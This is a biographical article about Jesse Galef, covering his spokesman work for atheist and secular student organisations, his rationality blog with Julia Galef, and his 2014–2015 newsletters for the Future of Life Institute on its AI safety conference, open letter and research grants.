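# Jesse Galef: career in secular advocacy, the rationality community and the Future of Life Institute

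## Spokesman for atheist and humanist organisations, to 2014

Jesse Galef is an American communications professional who spoke to the press for national atheist and humanist organisations until about 2014. He also wrote a blog on rational thinking with his sister, the writer Julia Galef, and later produced newsletters and announcements for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a nonprofit that started in the Boston area in March 2014 and works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

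Galef's early employers belonged to the secular movement, the American organisations that represent atheists, humanists and other nonreligious people and defend the separation of church and state. It overlaps with the skeptic movement, whose groups promote critical thinking and test paranormal and pseudoscientific claims. The rationality community is the people around the forum LessWrong and related groups who study how to reason and decide better. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which is also the Future of Life Institute's subject.

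The Secular Coalition for America's *Journalists' Toolkit* (2014), a guide for reporters, defines a secularist as anyone who believes religion should be separate from government, including people who believe in God. Galef usually used "secular students" more narrowly, to mean students who are not religious. This difference caused some trouble for a campaign he promoted in 2013.

### Chapel Hill and the first two employers

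According to ReligionLink, a directory of sources for journalists who cover religion, Galef has a degree from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and led its club for nonreligious students. He was also active in two Christian groups there, the Orthodox Christian Fellowship and Christian Apologetics of Carolina (apologetics is the reasoned defence of Christian belief). The entry does not include his graduation year or his reasons for taking part in the Christian groups.

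He then worked for the American Humanist Association and the Secular Coalition for America, though it is unclear which came first. The association, founded in 1941, promotes the idea that people can be good without a god through lawsuits, lobbying, advertising and publishing. His title and dates there are unknown. ReligionLink and the Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Jesse Galef*, both list the association as a former employer without further detail.

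The Secular Coalition is an advocacy group in Washington that lobbies Congress on behalf of other nontheist organisations. It dates from 2002, according to the Barack Obama Presidential Library's *Secular Coalition for America*, and by 2014 it represented more than 200 groups. Galef was its spokesman early in Obama's presidency. The Immanent Frame, a blog on religion and public life, excerpted an article in which the journalist David Gibson noted that Obama invoked Jesus more regularly than George W. Bush had. The excerpt is undated, but Gibson's description of what Obama had done "since November" suggests that it is from 2009.

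Galef told Gibson that the coalition would rather hear less religious rhetoric, but that such talk was "the norm" for presidents and "not a battle we're looking to fight". Gibson reported that the coalition was troubled instead by policy, specifically Obama's apparent tolerance of religious discrimination in hiring for faith-based programmes and his compromise on embryonic stem cell research. As a lobbying group, the coalition had to talk this way because it needed the administration to listen on hiring rules, and complaining about the president's vocabulary would have lost goodwill without gaining anything.

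### The Secular Student Alliance

Galef's longest post was at the Secular Student Alliance, a nonprofit in Columbus, Ohio, that has organised and supported atheist, agnostic and humanist groups at colleges and high schools since 2000. According to his FLI biography, he was the alliance's communications director for four years. No staff announcement gives his start date. The best evidence is a job advertisement that the Secular Student Alliance (2009) sent out on 15 December 2009 for a "Communications and Administrative Assistant", to start on or around 2 February 2010. Galef probably took this job, though the advertisement does not name him and the title is more junior than the one he later held.

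If this was his job, it was modest at first. The new employee would be the third full-time member of staff and earn $28,000 a year. The duties were writing press releases, taking media calls, running the newsletter, website and social media accounts, entering accounting data and installing printers. Applicants had to write a sample press release announcing their own hiring and say whether they would be publicly known as supporters of the Alliance's two most controversial aims: equal rights and respect for nonbelievers, and "profound skepticism of supernatural claims". The second aim belongs as much to the skeptic movement as to the secular movement, so taking the job meant committing to both.

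Galef was communications director by 10 February 2011, when the CNN Belief Blog (2011) quoted him in that role. The Alliance had doubled in two years to 250 affiliates, which he called evidence of "a major shift in our society". It had counted over 190 groups when it placed the advertisement, and it went on to count 320 campus chapters by November 2011 and more than 350 groups by August 2014. The Alliance did grow, but the number of affiliates is an awkward measure of belief, because it rises when existing clubs sign up or a small office gets better at recruiting, as well as when students lose their faith.

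His most direct argument with religious institutions came that autumn. White (2011), in *At America's religious campuses, atheist groups operate underground*, reported that the University of Dayton, a Catholic university, had twice refused to recognise a Society of Freethinkers, so its 15 or so members met in an off-campus café. Notre Dame and Baylor had turned down similar clubs. Galef answered that the universities had misunderstood the clubs' purpose, which was to give students exploring nonbelief "a safe place", not to promote atheism. He said that if Dayton valued discussion, community and compassion, it should stop refusing secular students "the same rights religious students have".

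James Fitz, a vice president at Dayton, replied that the university could support a gay student club without condoning its members' orientation, and could approve Muslim and Jewish clubs because they involved faith in God. On this view, an atheist club conflicts with the university's purpose in a way that the others do not. The position is coherent, and Galef's appeal to "rights" doesn't really answer it, since a private religious university may set its own terms for clubs. The better evidence for his side was that an atheist group at DePaul, also a Catholic university, met with the administration's support, so Dayton's Catholic identity did not force it to refuse one. Suzanne Kilgannon, who directed student involvement at DePaul, told White that open inquiry into faith and its absence fitted the Catholic mission.

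### The Reason Rally

While he worked for the Alliance, Galef also handled publicity for the Reason Rally, a gathering of nonbelievers on the National Mall in Washington on 24 March 2012. Twenty nontheist organisations sponsored it. Two days beforehand, The Washington Times (2012) gave his title as director of publicity for the Reason Rally Coalition; it is unknown when he took on the role. The organisers timed the rally for political effect, while Congress was in session and the Republican presidential contest was under way. Galef told the newspaper that the coalition wanted greater separation of church and state and the repeal of laws that grant religious groups special privileges.

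In 2008, researchers at the Institute for the Study of Secularism in Society and Culture surveyed Americans and found that 15 percent called themselves religious skeptics, while 22 percent of people of high school and college age were skeptical of faith or openly atheist. Galef called the gap "a sign of things to come". An age gap alone is not enough to support that forecast, because young people may turn to religion as they get older. The longer trend does support it. According to figures that the Secular Coalition for America gathered for journalists, the share of American adults with no religious affiliation rose from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 19.6 percent in 2012.

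His related claim, that nonbelievers were an underrated force among voters, is less well supported. The same guide puts the unaffiliated at 12 percent of the vote in the 2012 presidential election, far below their share of the population, and only about a third of the unaffiliated called themselves atheists or agnostics. The unaffiliated were a large potential constituency, but many of them did not vote.

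The organisers had suggested that 30,000 people might come. *Atheists rally on National Mall in show of political force* (Winston, 2012) put the crowd at between 8,000 and 10,000, about three times the turnout of a similar march ten years earlier, despite steady and sometimes heavy rain. The earlier crowd had been mostly white, male and over 40, while this one was largely under 30, at least half female, and included many people of colour. Galef told Winston that diversity was a major goal of the sponsors: "We can't succeed if we are only coming from one demographic."

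Some of the opposition was about belief. A Christian group called True Reason planned to send about 40 students through the crowd with water and a booklet on why Christianity is a rational faith. David Silverman, the president of American Atheists and co-chair of the rally coalition, called the effort "pathetic". This was an odd response from Galef's side, given that their publicity director had spent part of his time at college in a Christian apologetics group. The newspaper's report includes no comment from him on the students.

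Criticism of the rally's tone was more relevant to his job. The rally aimed partly to change negative stereotypes of atheists, and Barbara King, who wrote for the broadcaster NPR, asked whether the biologist Richard Dawkins, a famously blunt critic of religion, was the right headline speaker for that. An atheist blogger retorted in *Vocational hazards* (Butterflies and Wheels, 2012) that King simply thought it wrong to call absurd beliefs absurd. Religioscope's *Washington rally shows atheist influence and bid for greater acceptance* (2012) also described attacks on religion going "hand-in-hand" with calls for acceptance. The magazine Salvo satirised the rally in *Rally for Nothing*, a monologue by an imaginary public relations consultant to the atheists.

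The retort to King misses her point, because mocking a belief may fail to win over the neighbours even if the belief is absurd. Their reaction mattered because the rally asked politicians to court nonbelievers. In his quoted remarks, Galef talked about numbers, laws and who was in the crowd, and left the ridicule to the speakers.

### The Secular Safe Zone

The Secular Safe Zone campaign best shows how Galef argued. It trained adults and students to act as visible allies of nonreligious students, and was modelled on the safe zones that gay rights advocates had set up in schools. The Secular Student Alliance's *Resource Guide for Allies* (2012) shows that work on the campaign had begun by that year, but the public announcement came later. Brenneman (2013), in *How Many Kinds of Safe Zones Does a School Need?*, reported it on 28 August as that week's news. Allies put a coloured sticker on an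 office or classroom door. Religion News Service's *'Secular safe zones' offer campus shelter to atheist students* describes one at Utah State University that marked Professor Robert Schmidt's office as a place to get advice about bullying or discrimination.

Galef gave his longest explanation of the idea in an interview with a friend who blogged on Patheos, a website that hosts writers of many religions and none. The interview, *Safe Zones for Secular Students*, is undated but treats the project as new. He starts with students who face bullying and do not know whom to ask for help. His examples range from an offhand remark that atheists are unwelcome in America to vandalism and threats of violence. He says most of the mistreatment comes from misconceptions about atheists, an explanation a religious reader can accept without feeling accused. The programme's remedy is to give students someone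 nearby who understands.

Galef's interviewer asked why the space should be called secular, since a place to question and discuss ideas sounded like any school. Galef cited a scene from the television drama *The West Wing* in which a White House aide argues that school prayer matters because of the fourth grader who gets beaten up at recess for sitting it out, rather than because of a constitutional principle. He added that schools should welcome every student, whatever their sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion, and that anti-atheist discrimination was "out of hand" and often had the school's approval.

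That last claim needed evidence, and in the interview he offered only the stories that reached his office. An organisation for secular students will hear from the ones with complaints. The Secular Coalition cites broader figures from two surveys, though they are not about schools. In a 2008 survey, 41 percent of self-identified atheists reported discrimination over the previous five years. In a 2014 Pew survey, people rated religious groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and atheists scored an average of 50 among people who knew one and 29 among people who did not. This fits Galef's theory that unfamiliarity drives the hostility, although people who already dislike atheists may also be the least likely to learn that a friend is one.

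Galef told an interviewer that religious teachers could put up a sticker, and compared them to straight allies of gay students. He also invited guidance counselors, chaplains and Boy Scout leaders to take the training, although the Boy Scouts did not admit atheists at the time. He was more tentative about what "safety" meant. His first impression was that a student should be able to walk away from a discussion without giving up an education, and that people deserve respect even where their ideas do not. When the interviewer asked which other groups needed a zone of their own, he said he wasn't qualified to answer. He then gave a probability, as people in the rationality community often do, putting "perhaps 65%" on someone naming a group he would kick himself for missing.

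The interviewer liked the project but had one reservation about its name. "Secular" can mean that a space presumes no particular religion or that religious reasons are unwelcome in it, and she thought students and teachers could easily take it in the second sense. It would be strange, she wrote, if a student could appeal to Kant's universal law but not to Christ. Galef welcomed chaplains to run zones, but this left open what believers could say inside one, and the name could make the project seem less welcoming to them.

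He was less careful with newspapers. Hot Air's *Atheist students use federal law to pursue same rights as Christians* (1 October 2013) quoted him as saying that "Christianity is so prevalent in society that it's taken as the norm", which many atheists found "off-putting". He added that the Alliance was borrowing tactics from the gay rights movement, a remark that The College Fix traced to an interview with The Washington Times. Four years earlier he had used the same word, "norm", to play down Obama's religious language. Being put off is also a much weaker grievance than being threatened, which made his complaint easy for opponents to attack.

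Two days later, in *26 campus 'safe houses' will help protect atheists from religion*, Byfield (2013) wrote that Galef had announced that Christianity was so prevalent on American campuses that atheist students needed refuges from it. As quoted in Hot Air, Galef was speaking about society and did not ask for refuges. Byfield then argued that atheism demands great faith, since an atheist must attribute the origin of life to chance, and that doubting atheists needed something like a chapel. His arguments do not address whether students were being bullied.

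The Christian Post's *Atheist Group Sets Up 'Secular Safe Zones' for Non-Believing Students* raised a fairer doubt, whether the zones would unite students or marginalise them, and cited cases in which schools had stopped Christian pupils from writing or speaking about God. It also quoted Galef's call for "teachers, guidance counselors, librarians, RAs [resident advisers in student housing], even chaplains" to take part, which amounts to a reply. Nonbelievers had objections too. A post on the secular site The Secular Frontier, headed "A Solution In Search of a Problem", asked why anyone needed such zones. Galef's case against that charge rested on students' reports. He had told Religion News Service, "We heard too many stories of bullying and harassment".

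In its first autumn, the programme had zones at only 26 high schools and colleges in 14 states. Galef told a sympathetic HuffPost columnist that he was optimistic because the gay rights movement had made "incredible strides" and people in his own movement expected to make at least as much progress.

The last dated record of Galef as the Alliance's communications director is a press release of 21 October from Secular Woman (2013), a feminist atheist organisation. By late August 2014 the Secular Coalition was sending reporters to Jamila Bey instead, apparently the journalist who had helped to organise the Reason Rally. Galef left at some point in those ten months. Counting back four years puts his start between October 2009 and August 2010, which is consistent with the job the Alliance advertised in February 2010.

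## Measure of Doubt and the rationality community, from 2011

In 2011, while working for the Secular Student Alliance, Galef started a blog called Measure of Doubt with his sister Julia. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Julia had studied statistics at Columbia University and worked as a freelance journalist. In 2010 she and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had launched Rationally Speaking, a podcast about rationality and skepticism that the New York City Skeptics sponsored.

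On 1 April 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a frequent writer on LessWrong, recommended the new blog to the forum's readers. LessWrong was difficult for newcomers. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in March 2009 and added his earlier posts, which he organised into themed "sequences" to be read in order, according to the EA Forum. Muehlhauser said the Galefs were writing for a much broader audience. He suggested sending the blog to people who had no patience for the sequences, or for long posts about Bayesian updating (revising a probability as evidence comes in) and how the possibility that we live in a simulation affects decision theory.

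His notice was mostly about Julia, and he admitted knowing less about Jesse. He praised a video in which she separated three meanings of "rationality": the unfeeling logic of film characters, the skill of forming accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality) and the skill of achieving one's goals (instrumental rationality). He also liked her explanation of the mirror paradox, the puzzle of why a mirror seems to swap left and right but not up and down. The usual answer is that a mirror swaps front and back, and that "left" and "right" are confusing because they depend on which way a body faces. The puzzle needs no mathematics, so it suited readers who would not finish a long series of posts.

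Jesse replied in the comments that LessWrong had had "a significant influence" on him, particularly the sequence *A Human's Guide to Words*. He had drawn on it heavily for a talk about effective communication and expected it to be prominent in several more. He also hoped to write posts closer to LessWrong's style, beyond "basic recaps of the map-territory". His praise was more specific than politeness required, though as a new blogger he had reason to flatter the forum that had just recommended him. No recording of the talk has surfaced, nor any record of its title or audience.

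### *A Human's Guide to Words*

The "map-territory" idea comes from a slogan, "The map is not the territory". *Skill*, a later LessWrong essay, credits A. E. van Vogt's Null-A novels with putting it into fiction, as the motto of their hero, Gilbert Gosseyn. A person's beliefs are the map and the world is the territory, so changing a belief does not change the fact it is about. Yudkowsky's series from early 2008 applies this to language. Words are part of the map, and people often argue over words while thinking they disagree about facts.

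Yudkowsky's main example is the old question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says yes and Barry says no. Yudkowsky has them play a version of the party game Taboo, in which players must describe a thing without using its name. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says that nobody has an experience of hearing. Each accepts the other's statement, and they would predict the same result for any measurement in the forest, so their dispute was about which of the two things to call "sound".

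Yudkowsky advises trying to do without a troublesome word before trying to define it. This helps public speakers, because offering a definition usually starts a second argument about whose definition is right. For example, an atheist spokesman might well be asked whether a religious person can be rational. Without the word "rational", this breaks into smaller questions. One is whether a believer can be intelligent and reason well. The answer is plainly yes, since Robert Aumann, who won a Nobel prize for his work in game theory, is an observant Jew. Another is whether the evidence supports the believer's religion. An atheist can answer yes to the first and no to the second without contradicting himself or insulting anyone.

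The second idea is to look for the purpose behind a question. Yudkowsky imagines a factory worker who sorts blue, egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" from red cubes called "rubes". Almost all the bleggs contain the metal vanadium, and almost all the rubes contain palladium. Then a purple egg comes down the line, and the worker asks whether it is really a blegg. If the factory sorts the objects for their metal, he needs to know whether this one contains vanadium. Once he has checked, asking whether it is really a blegg serves no further purpose. A speaker asked a question such as "Is atheism a belief?" can likewise find out what the questioner wants to know and answer that.

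The third idea is a warning about arguments from the dictionary. Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin", which the dictionary defines as a person with green eyes and black hair, but which people also associate with crime. Someone sees a stranger with green eyes and black hair, declares him a wiggin by definition, and warns everyone that he might steal the silverware. The definition covers only eyes and hair, and the accusation of theft rests on the word's association with crime. Yudkowsky's real example is "atheism is a religion". People who argue for it from a definition usually care about a further claim that the definition does not establish, such as that atheists also rely on faith. The columnist who attacked the Secular Safe Zones in 2013 made that claim about faith openly, so an atheist could at least answer it.

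It is not known how Galef used any of this in his talk. He did not always use the method afterwards. About two years later, his Safe Zone interviewer was troubled by two senses of "secular", the same kind of ambiguity as in the falling tree example. The remedy would have been to drop the word and say which sense was meant on the sticker.

The method has limits for an advocate. In Galef's argument with the University of Dayton, giving up the word "rights" would have shown exactly where the two sides differed, but they would still have disagreed about what a Catholic university is for.

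Yudkowsky was also much harsher about religion than Galef was in public. In the essay on Taboo, he recommends asking believers to say what they believe in without using the word "God", and predicts that most will be unable to answer. Galef could use the technique without Yudkowsky's contempt, and the surviving quotations from his years as a spokesman suggest that he didn't adopt that contempt.

### A reading list for Hogwarts

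Galef's post that spread furthest outside the rationality community was probably *What Would a Rational Gryffindor Read?*, which listed four shelves of books, one for each Hogwarts house in the Harry Potter novels. He got the idea while reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a Harry who has learned science before he learns magic. Galef thought there was "a lot of potential for interesting reading in each house", according to MuggleNet's *MeasureofDoubt.com questions "What Would a Rational Gryffindor Read?"*, which reprinted part of the post. A LessWrong commenter singled out another of his posts, "Why Asking Why Isn't Enough".

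| House | Trait in the novels | Galef's subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ravenclaw | Cleverness | Philosophy of mind, cognitive science, mathematics |
| Gryffindor | Courage | Combat, ethics, democracy |
| Slytherin | Ambition | Persuasion, rhetoric, political machination |
| Hufflepuff | Loyalty and hard work | Productivity, happiness, the game theory of cooperation |

Galef's list has reading for all four houses and is based on the distinction in his sister's video. The Ravenclaw books are mostly about forming accurate beliefs, while much of the reading for the other houses is about getting things done, and he treats both as subjects for a rational reader. Good reasoning is as useful to people who want to win a fight or an election as it is to people who want to understand the mind.

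Galef's cleverest choice is game theory for Hufflepuff. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and one of its better-known findings is that cooperation can benefit even selfish players if they expect to meet again. That gives readers of the novels, who tend to think of Hufflepuffs as nice but a bit dim, a reason to see their loyalty as good strategy too.

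The scheme is less convincing where it separates ethics from persuasion. It assigns ethics to Gryffindor and persuasion to Slytherin, which is true to the novels but strange for a man who was paid to persuade people of a cause he believed in. A list like this also includes no argument for its categories and depends on readers recognising the houses and enjoying the fit. MuggleNet asked its readers whether Galef's view of the houses was "too limited".

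Measure of Doubt was meant to reach readers beyond LessWrong, so where the excerpt appeared matters as much as its content. MuggleNet, the Harry Potter fan site that ran it, described the blog as a home for theoretical discussions and puzzles about philosophy, mathematics and science. The MuggleNet writer had heard about the post from a roommate. Some Harry Potter fans therefore came across a reading list on cognitive science and game theory without looking for one, though it is not known how many read any of the books.

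### The Center for Applied Rationality

Julia's next project taught the same material in workshops. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, began in January 2012, and she was its president until 2016. She told the audience at Skepticon 5, a skeptics' conference, that she had left New York for Berkeley, California, to run it (*Transcript of Julia Galef's talk at Skepticon 5*).

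CFAR soon met the problem that Measure of Doubt was meant to solve. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*, a LessWrong question-and-answer thread, a member of the organisation recalled that the first workshops had worked only for people who had already read the sequences. By the end of 2013, CFAR was reporting that newcomers were mostly happy too, among them a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher. The thread also records a worry that many alumni had not read the sequences and felt no need to make the reasoning behind their worldview explicit so that others could build on it. The same worry applies to a popular blog, whose readers may enjoy the puzzles and book lists without ever taking up the habits of thought behind them.

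CFAR's account of its origins, quoted on the EA Forum, lists Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its four founders. No known source shows that Jesse worked, taught or volunteered there, or attended a workshop. He was still speaking for the Secular Student Alliance in October 2013, so a staff job in CFAR's first two years is unlikely, though he could still have attended a workshop. The early workshops suited people who, like him, read the sequences, but that is not evidence that he went to one.

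Jesse Galef's documented link to the rationality community is through his sister and the blog they shared, Measure of Doubt. When she spoke at Skepticon IV in 2011, the host introduced her as co-author of the blog "with her brother Jesse", according to the transcript in *Communicating rationality to the public*. When she returned a year later as CFAR's president, the presenter called it simply "her blog".

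## Writing for the Future of Life Institute, 2014 and 2015, and afterwards

By November 2014 Galef was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which was then eight months old. Its five founders were Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre, the Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who was its president. They launched it publicly on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. According to *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), the panel discussed synthetic biology, personal genetics, the economic effects of new technology, autonomous weapons and the long-term future of AI.

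The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) quoted a description of the institute as a "volunteer-run research and outreach organization". The institute now reports more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

The Future of Life Institute lists Galef with ten others under *Past Volunteers*. The listing does not show how much he did, since János Kramár, who is also on it, helped to organise the institute's first conference. Galef's biography on the site gives no title or dates for his role there and does not mention AI. It says he "works to promote critical thinking and improve the perception of atheists in America". Presumably the founders wanted him for his experience as a national spokesman. It is unclear when he joined, or what paid work he had at the time.

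The Future of Life Institute credits Galef with three newsletters and four short posts. Its site has two copies of each newsletter, dated a day apart. These dates are unreliable, but they are good enough to place his writing within a few weeks. The April 2015 newsletter is dated 1 and 2 April but describes a meeting on 4 April in the past tense. The January newsletter is dated 31 January and 1 February but gives 22 January as the date when grant applications open.

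### The first newsletter

Galef's *November 2014 Newsletter* was mostly a list of links. Four of its six news items were about AI. Of those four, three mentioned Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, and two mentioned the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the only AI researcher among these four people, were each mentioned once. Galef called one article "great" and another "fantastic", but did not summarise what any of these people thought, so subscribers who skipped the links would have learned little about why they were talking about AI.

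The newsletter covered biology in more detail, with findings that colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had sent back from a biosecurity meeting in London. About 12 American projects had stopped after the White House put a moratorium on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a virus more infectious or more deadly. A major group working on H5N1 bird flu had still not vaccinated its own researchers against it. The international convention on biological weapons had no means of enforcement. The item's complaint that vaccination "seems like an obvious safety protocol" is probably from the colleagues, because Galef introduced the findings as their report.

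He also announced the winners of an essay contest the institute had run with the Foundational Questions Institute, and recommended a Harvard talk on existential risk by the cosmologist Martin Rees, one of the institute's advisers. His job was to choose what busy subscribers might want to read, which took little writing and was much like the newsletter duties in the Secular Student Alliance's 2009 job advertisement.

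### The Puerto Rico conference

Galef had much bigger news to write about when the institute held its first conference, *The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges*, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, including AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics, according to *2015*, Conn's (2015) review of the institute's year. The organisers kept the press out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission.

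The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four main sessions in the programme. The first was about jobs and economic growth, and the second was about how and when researchers might create human-level AI. Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke in the third, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon far surpasses human beings.

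The last session dealt with law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the organisers wrote, the carmakers would get not 16,000 thank-you notes "but 16000 lawsuits". The joke is about liability, since the families of people killed by a safer car can sue even though it is impossible to identify the people it saves.

Galef is not among the seven local organisers, and the caption of the group photograph does not name him, but he could have attended and missed the photograph.

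In his four-sentence post about the event, *AI Conference*, Galef (2015) said that the aim was to find research directions that would "maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". Most of the post matches an unsigned notice, the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), almost word for word. The two substantive differences are that Galef wrote "many of the world's leading AI builders" where the notice makes the stronger claim of "the world's leading AI builders", and that he left out the ban on reporters. The notice is dated the first day of the conference but describes the event as finished, so it is impossible to tell which text came first. Galef may have drafted the institute's standard description or only trimmed it.

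### The open letter and its coverage

Galef's other post of 11 January announced the 2015 open letter, which nearly everyone at the conference had signed by the end, according to Conn. The Future of Life Institute published the full text in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories argued that AI had become good enough at tasks such as speech recognition that even small improvements were worth large sums, so investment in it would grow, as would its effects on society. They said the field had until then mostly developed techniques without considering how people would use them. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They thought this research would need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and attached a longer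 document with examples of useful research.

The letter mattered because its signatories included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind; Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who were among the most prominent researchers in machine learning; and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Two months earlier, Galef's newsletter had relied mainly on Musk, Bostrom and Hawking. A sceptic could dismiss them as outsiders, but that objection was much weaker against people who built AI for a living. The letter eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures, though it is unclear whether Galef signed it.

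Galef (2015) wrote in a one-sentence summary in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* that "rapid progress in AI" made the research timely. The signatories had been more cautious, describing a consensus that AI research was "progressing steadily", although they also praised its "remarkable successes". "Rapid" sounds more urgent, but it may not have been Galef's word, and he left it out of the next newsletter.

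Under the summary he listed 13 outlets that had covered the letter, among them CNET, the BBC and Popular Science. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of misrepresenting a mild document as a call to protect humanity from machines. Neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. Krakovna told the magazine that the coverage alarmed her because the founders had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Selman said the letter was meant to calm the press. He was more worried about ordinary software that pursued its goals in unexpected ways, such as a mortgage company's system that broke privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data.

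Galef offered all the coverage as a "sample", with no warning that some of it was misleading. If his list linked to this Popular Science article, which came out a few days after the letter, someone must have added the link later, and it would have led readers to an attack on two of the other articles listed. A sentence on what the signatories had not claimed would have been useful, particularly to the researchers whose support the institute had just won, though a brief notice has little room for corrections and a long list of famous outlets helps a new organisation look important. Galef had seen newspapers exaggerate his own words about the Secular Safe Zones in 2013.

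Popular Science was also partly wrong to present superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a fringe interest that the letter's organisers had included for completeness. They had given it one of the conference's four main sessions. Prompted by Musk's money, the magazine soon added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject.

### Musk's gift

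Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Conn wrote that Musk announced the gift at the end of the conference, while the Cambridge-based Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) reported it on 15 January. Both accounts can be right if he told the participants first and the public ten days later. Most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest was for related research in fields such as economics, law and ethics. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later added its own funds, the institute planned to award $6 million of the gift through its first call for proposals.

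According to the institute's later press release, Musk donated because "all these leading AI researchers" were "saying that AI safety is important", and he agreed with them. The letter had therefore attracted publicity and, through its signatures, helped to persuade him to donate.

On 22 January, Galef published another very short post, this time about the gift, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015). Galef wrote that the institute was "delighted" and described the purpose as "keeping AI beneficial to humanity", close to Musk's own phrase. The post again listed press coverage, including a Christian Science Monitor report that began by saying that Musk had given the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks". As with the letter, Galef presented the coverage as proof of attention without commenting on the mockery or the robots.

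Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* covered the letter, the gift and the conference. In it he also welcomed Francesca Rossi, the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, to the institute's scientific advisory board. Every item concerned AI except a request to follow the institute on social media, whereas November's news had included biosecurity.

The list of outlets in this newsletter misprints the name of the technology site ZDNet as "Z, DNet". Conn's review of the year, published eleven months later, has the same list with the same error. Her account of a meeting on biotechnology also closely follows the wording of Galef's April newsletter. The institute's writers evidently copied from one another or from a shared file, so a phrase that appears under Galef's name may have been written first by someone else.

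### April and June 2015

Galef's last known newsletter, the *April 2015 Newsletter*, reported nearly 300 applications for the Musk-funded grants. Expert reviewers had invited about a quarter of the applicants to submit full proposals, and the institute hoped to name the winners by 1 July. Galef also announced a news site on existential risk with articles by researchers, journalists and the institute's volunteers.

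The institute had also met with the Harvard geneticist George Church and members of the Cambridge Working Group to discuss reducing the risks of biotechnology, and had endorsed the group's statement on the creation of potential pandemic pathogens. This was a more definite position than anything in the November newsletter, which had only passed on another institute's news on the subject.

The newsletter's boldest claim about AI was Galef's statement that Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak, the co-founders of Microsoft and Apple, had "joined the ranks of many AI experts" in expressing concern about superintelligent AI. Some experts were certainly concerned, but the open letter was poor evidence that many were. Its text does not mention superintelligence, although the attached research document does, and a researcher could sign it out of concern about privacy, self-driving cars or unemployment. Selman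 had also told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna had accused reporters of missing the difference between wanting research on safer AI and fearing superintelligence, and Galef's sentence blurred it too.

Galef's last signed item is a post from 6 June 2015, whose title and subject are unclear. An archive from the Future of Life Institute (2015) lists two posts for that day. Tegmark's *AI Ethics in Nature* (2015) recommends four articles in the journal *Nature*. The other post has no title in the archive and is presumably Galef's.

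None of his other six items contains an argument about AI that is recognisably his own, and they give a reader almost nothing to dispute except their emphasis. He wrote as "we", meaning the institute. This was partly because of the format, since readers don't expect a newsletter to contain its editor's philosophy, but the site also had room for personal essays. On 1 February 2015 it carried one by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of the Cambridge centre. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) argued that human-level AI was probably decades away and that people should use the time to learn how to understand and control AI systems, because "We can't assume we'll get it right by default."

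It is unclear whether Galef argued about AI under his own name elsewhere. He probably sympathized with the institute's concerns, since LessWrong had influenced him and its founder, Yudkowsky, had long worked on the dangers of advanced AI and sat on the intelligence explosion panel in Puerto Rico. Galef's volunteering for the institute is better evidence of sympathy, but it does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was or what he wanted anyone to do about it.

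### After June 2015

Galef was still active at the institute that summer. On 29 June it held a dinner for the media in San Francisco, where the speakers were Russell, Tallinn, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever. A photograph in Conn's review, apparently from that evening, shows Galef with the five founders, Bostrom and several others. The caption calls the group "beneficial-AI enthusiasts". This is the closest the institute came to describing his views on AI, though a photo caption is weak evidence of them.

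Two days later the institute announced its grants. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists six contacts, the five founders and Galef. This was a position of some trust for a volunteer. Reporters with questions about the programme might well have reached him first, as they had when he spoke for the Secular Student Alliance.

The announcement covered about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams, including money from Open Philanthropy. Three projects were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do, which is difficult because people often choose badly. Owain Evans, one of the grantees, pointed out that existing methods assumed people always plan well, so a system watching a procrastinator could conclude that he prefers to miss his deadlines. Other grants supported work on AI that explains its decisions to people and on human control of weapons. The largest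 grant, $1.5 million, was for a research centre under Bostrom.

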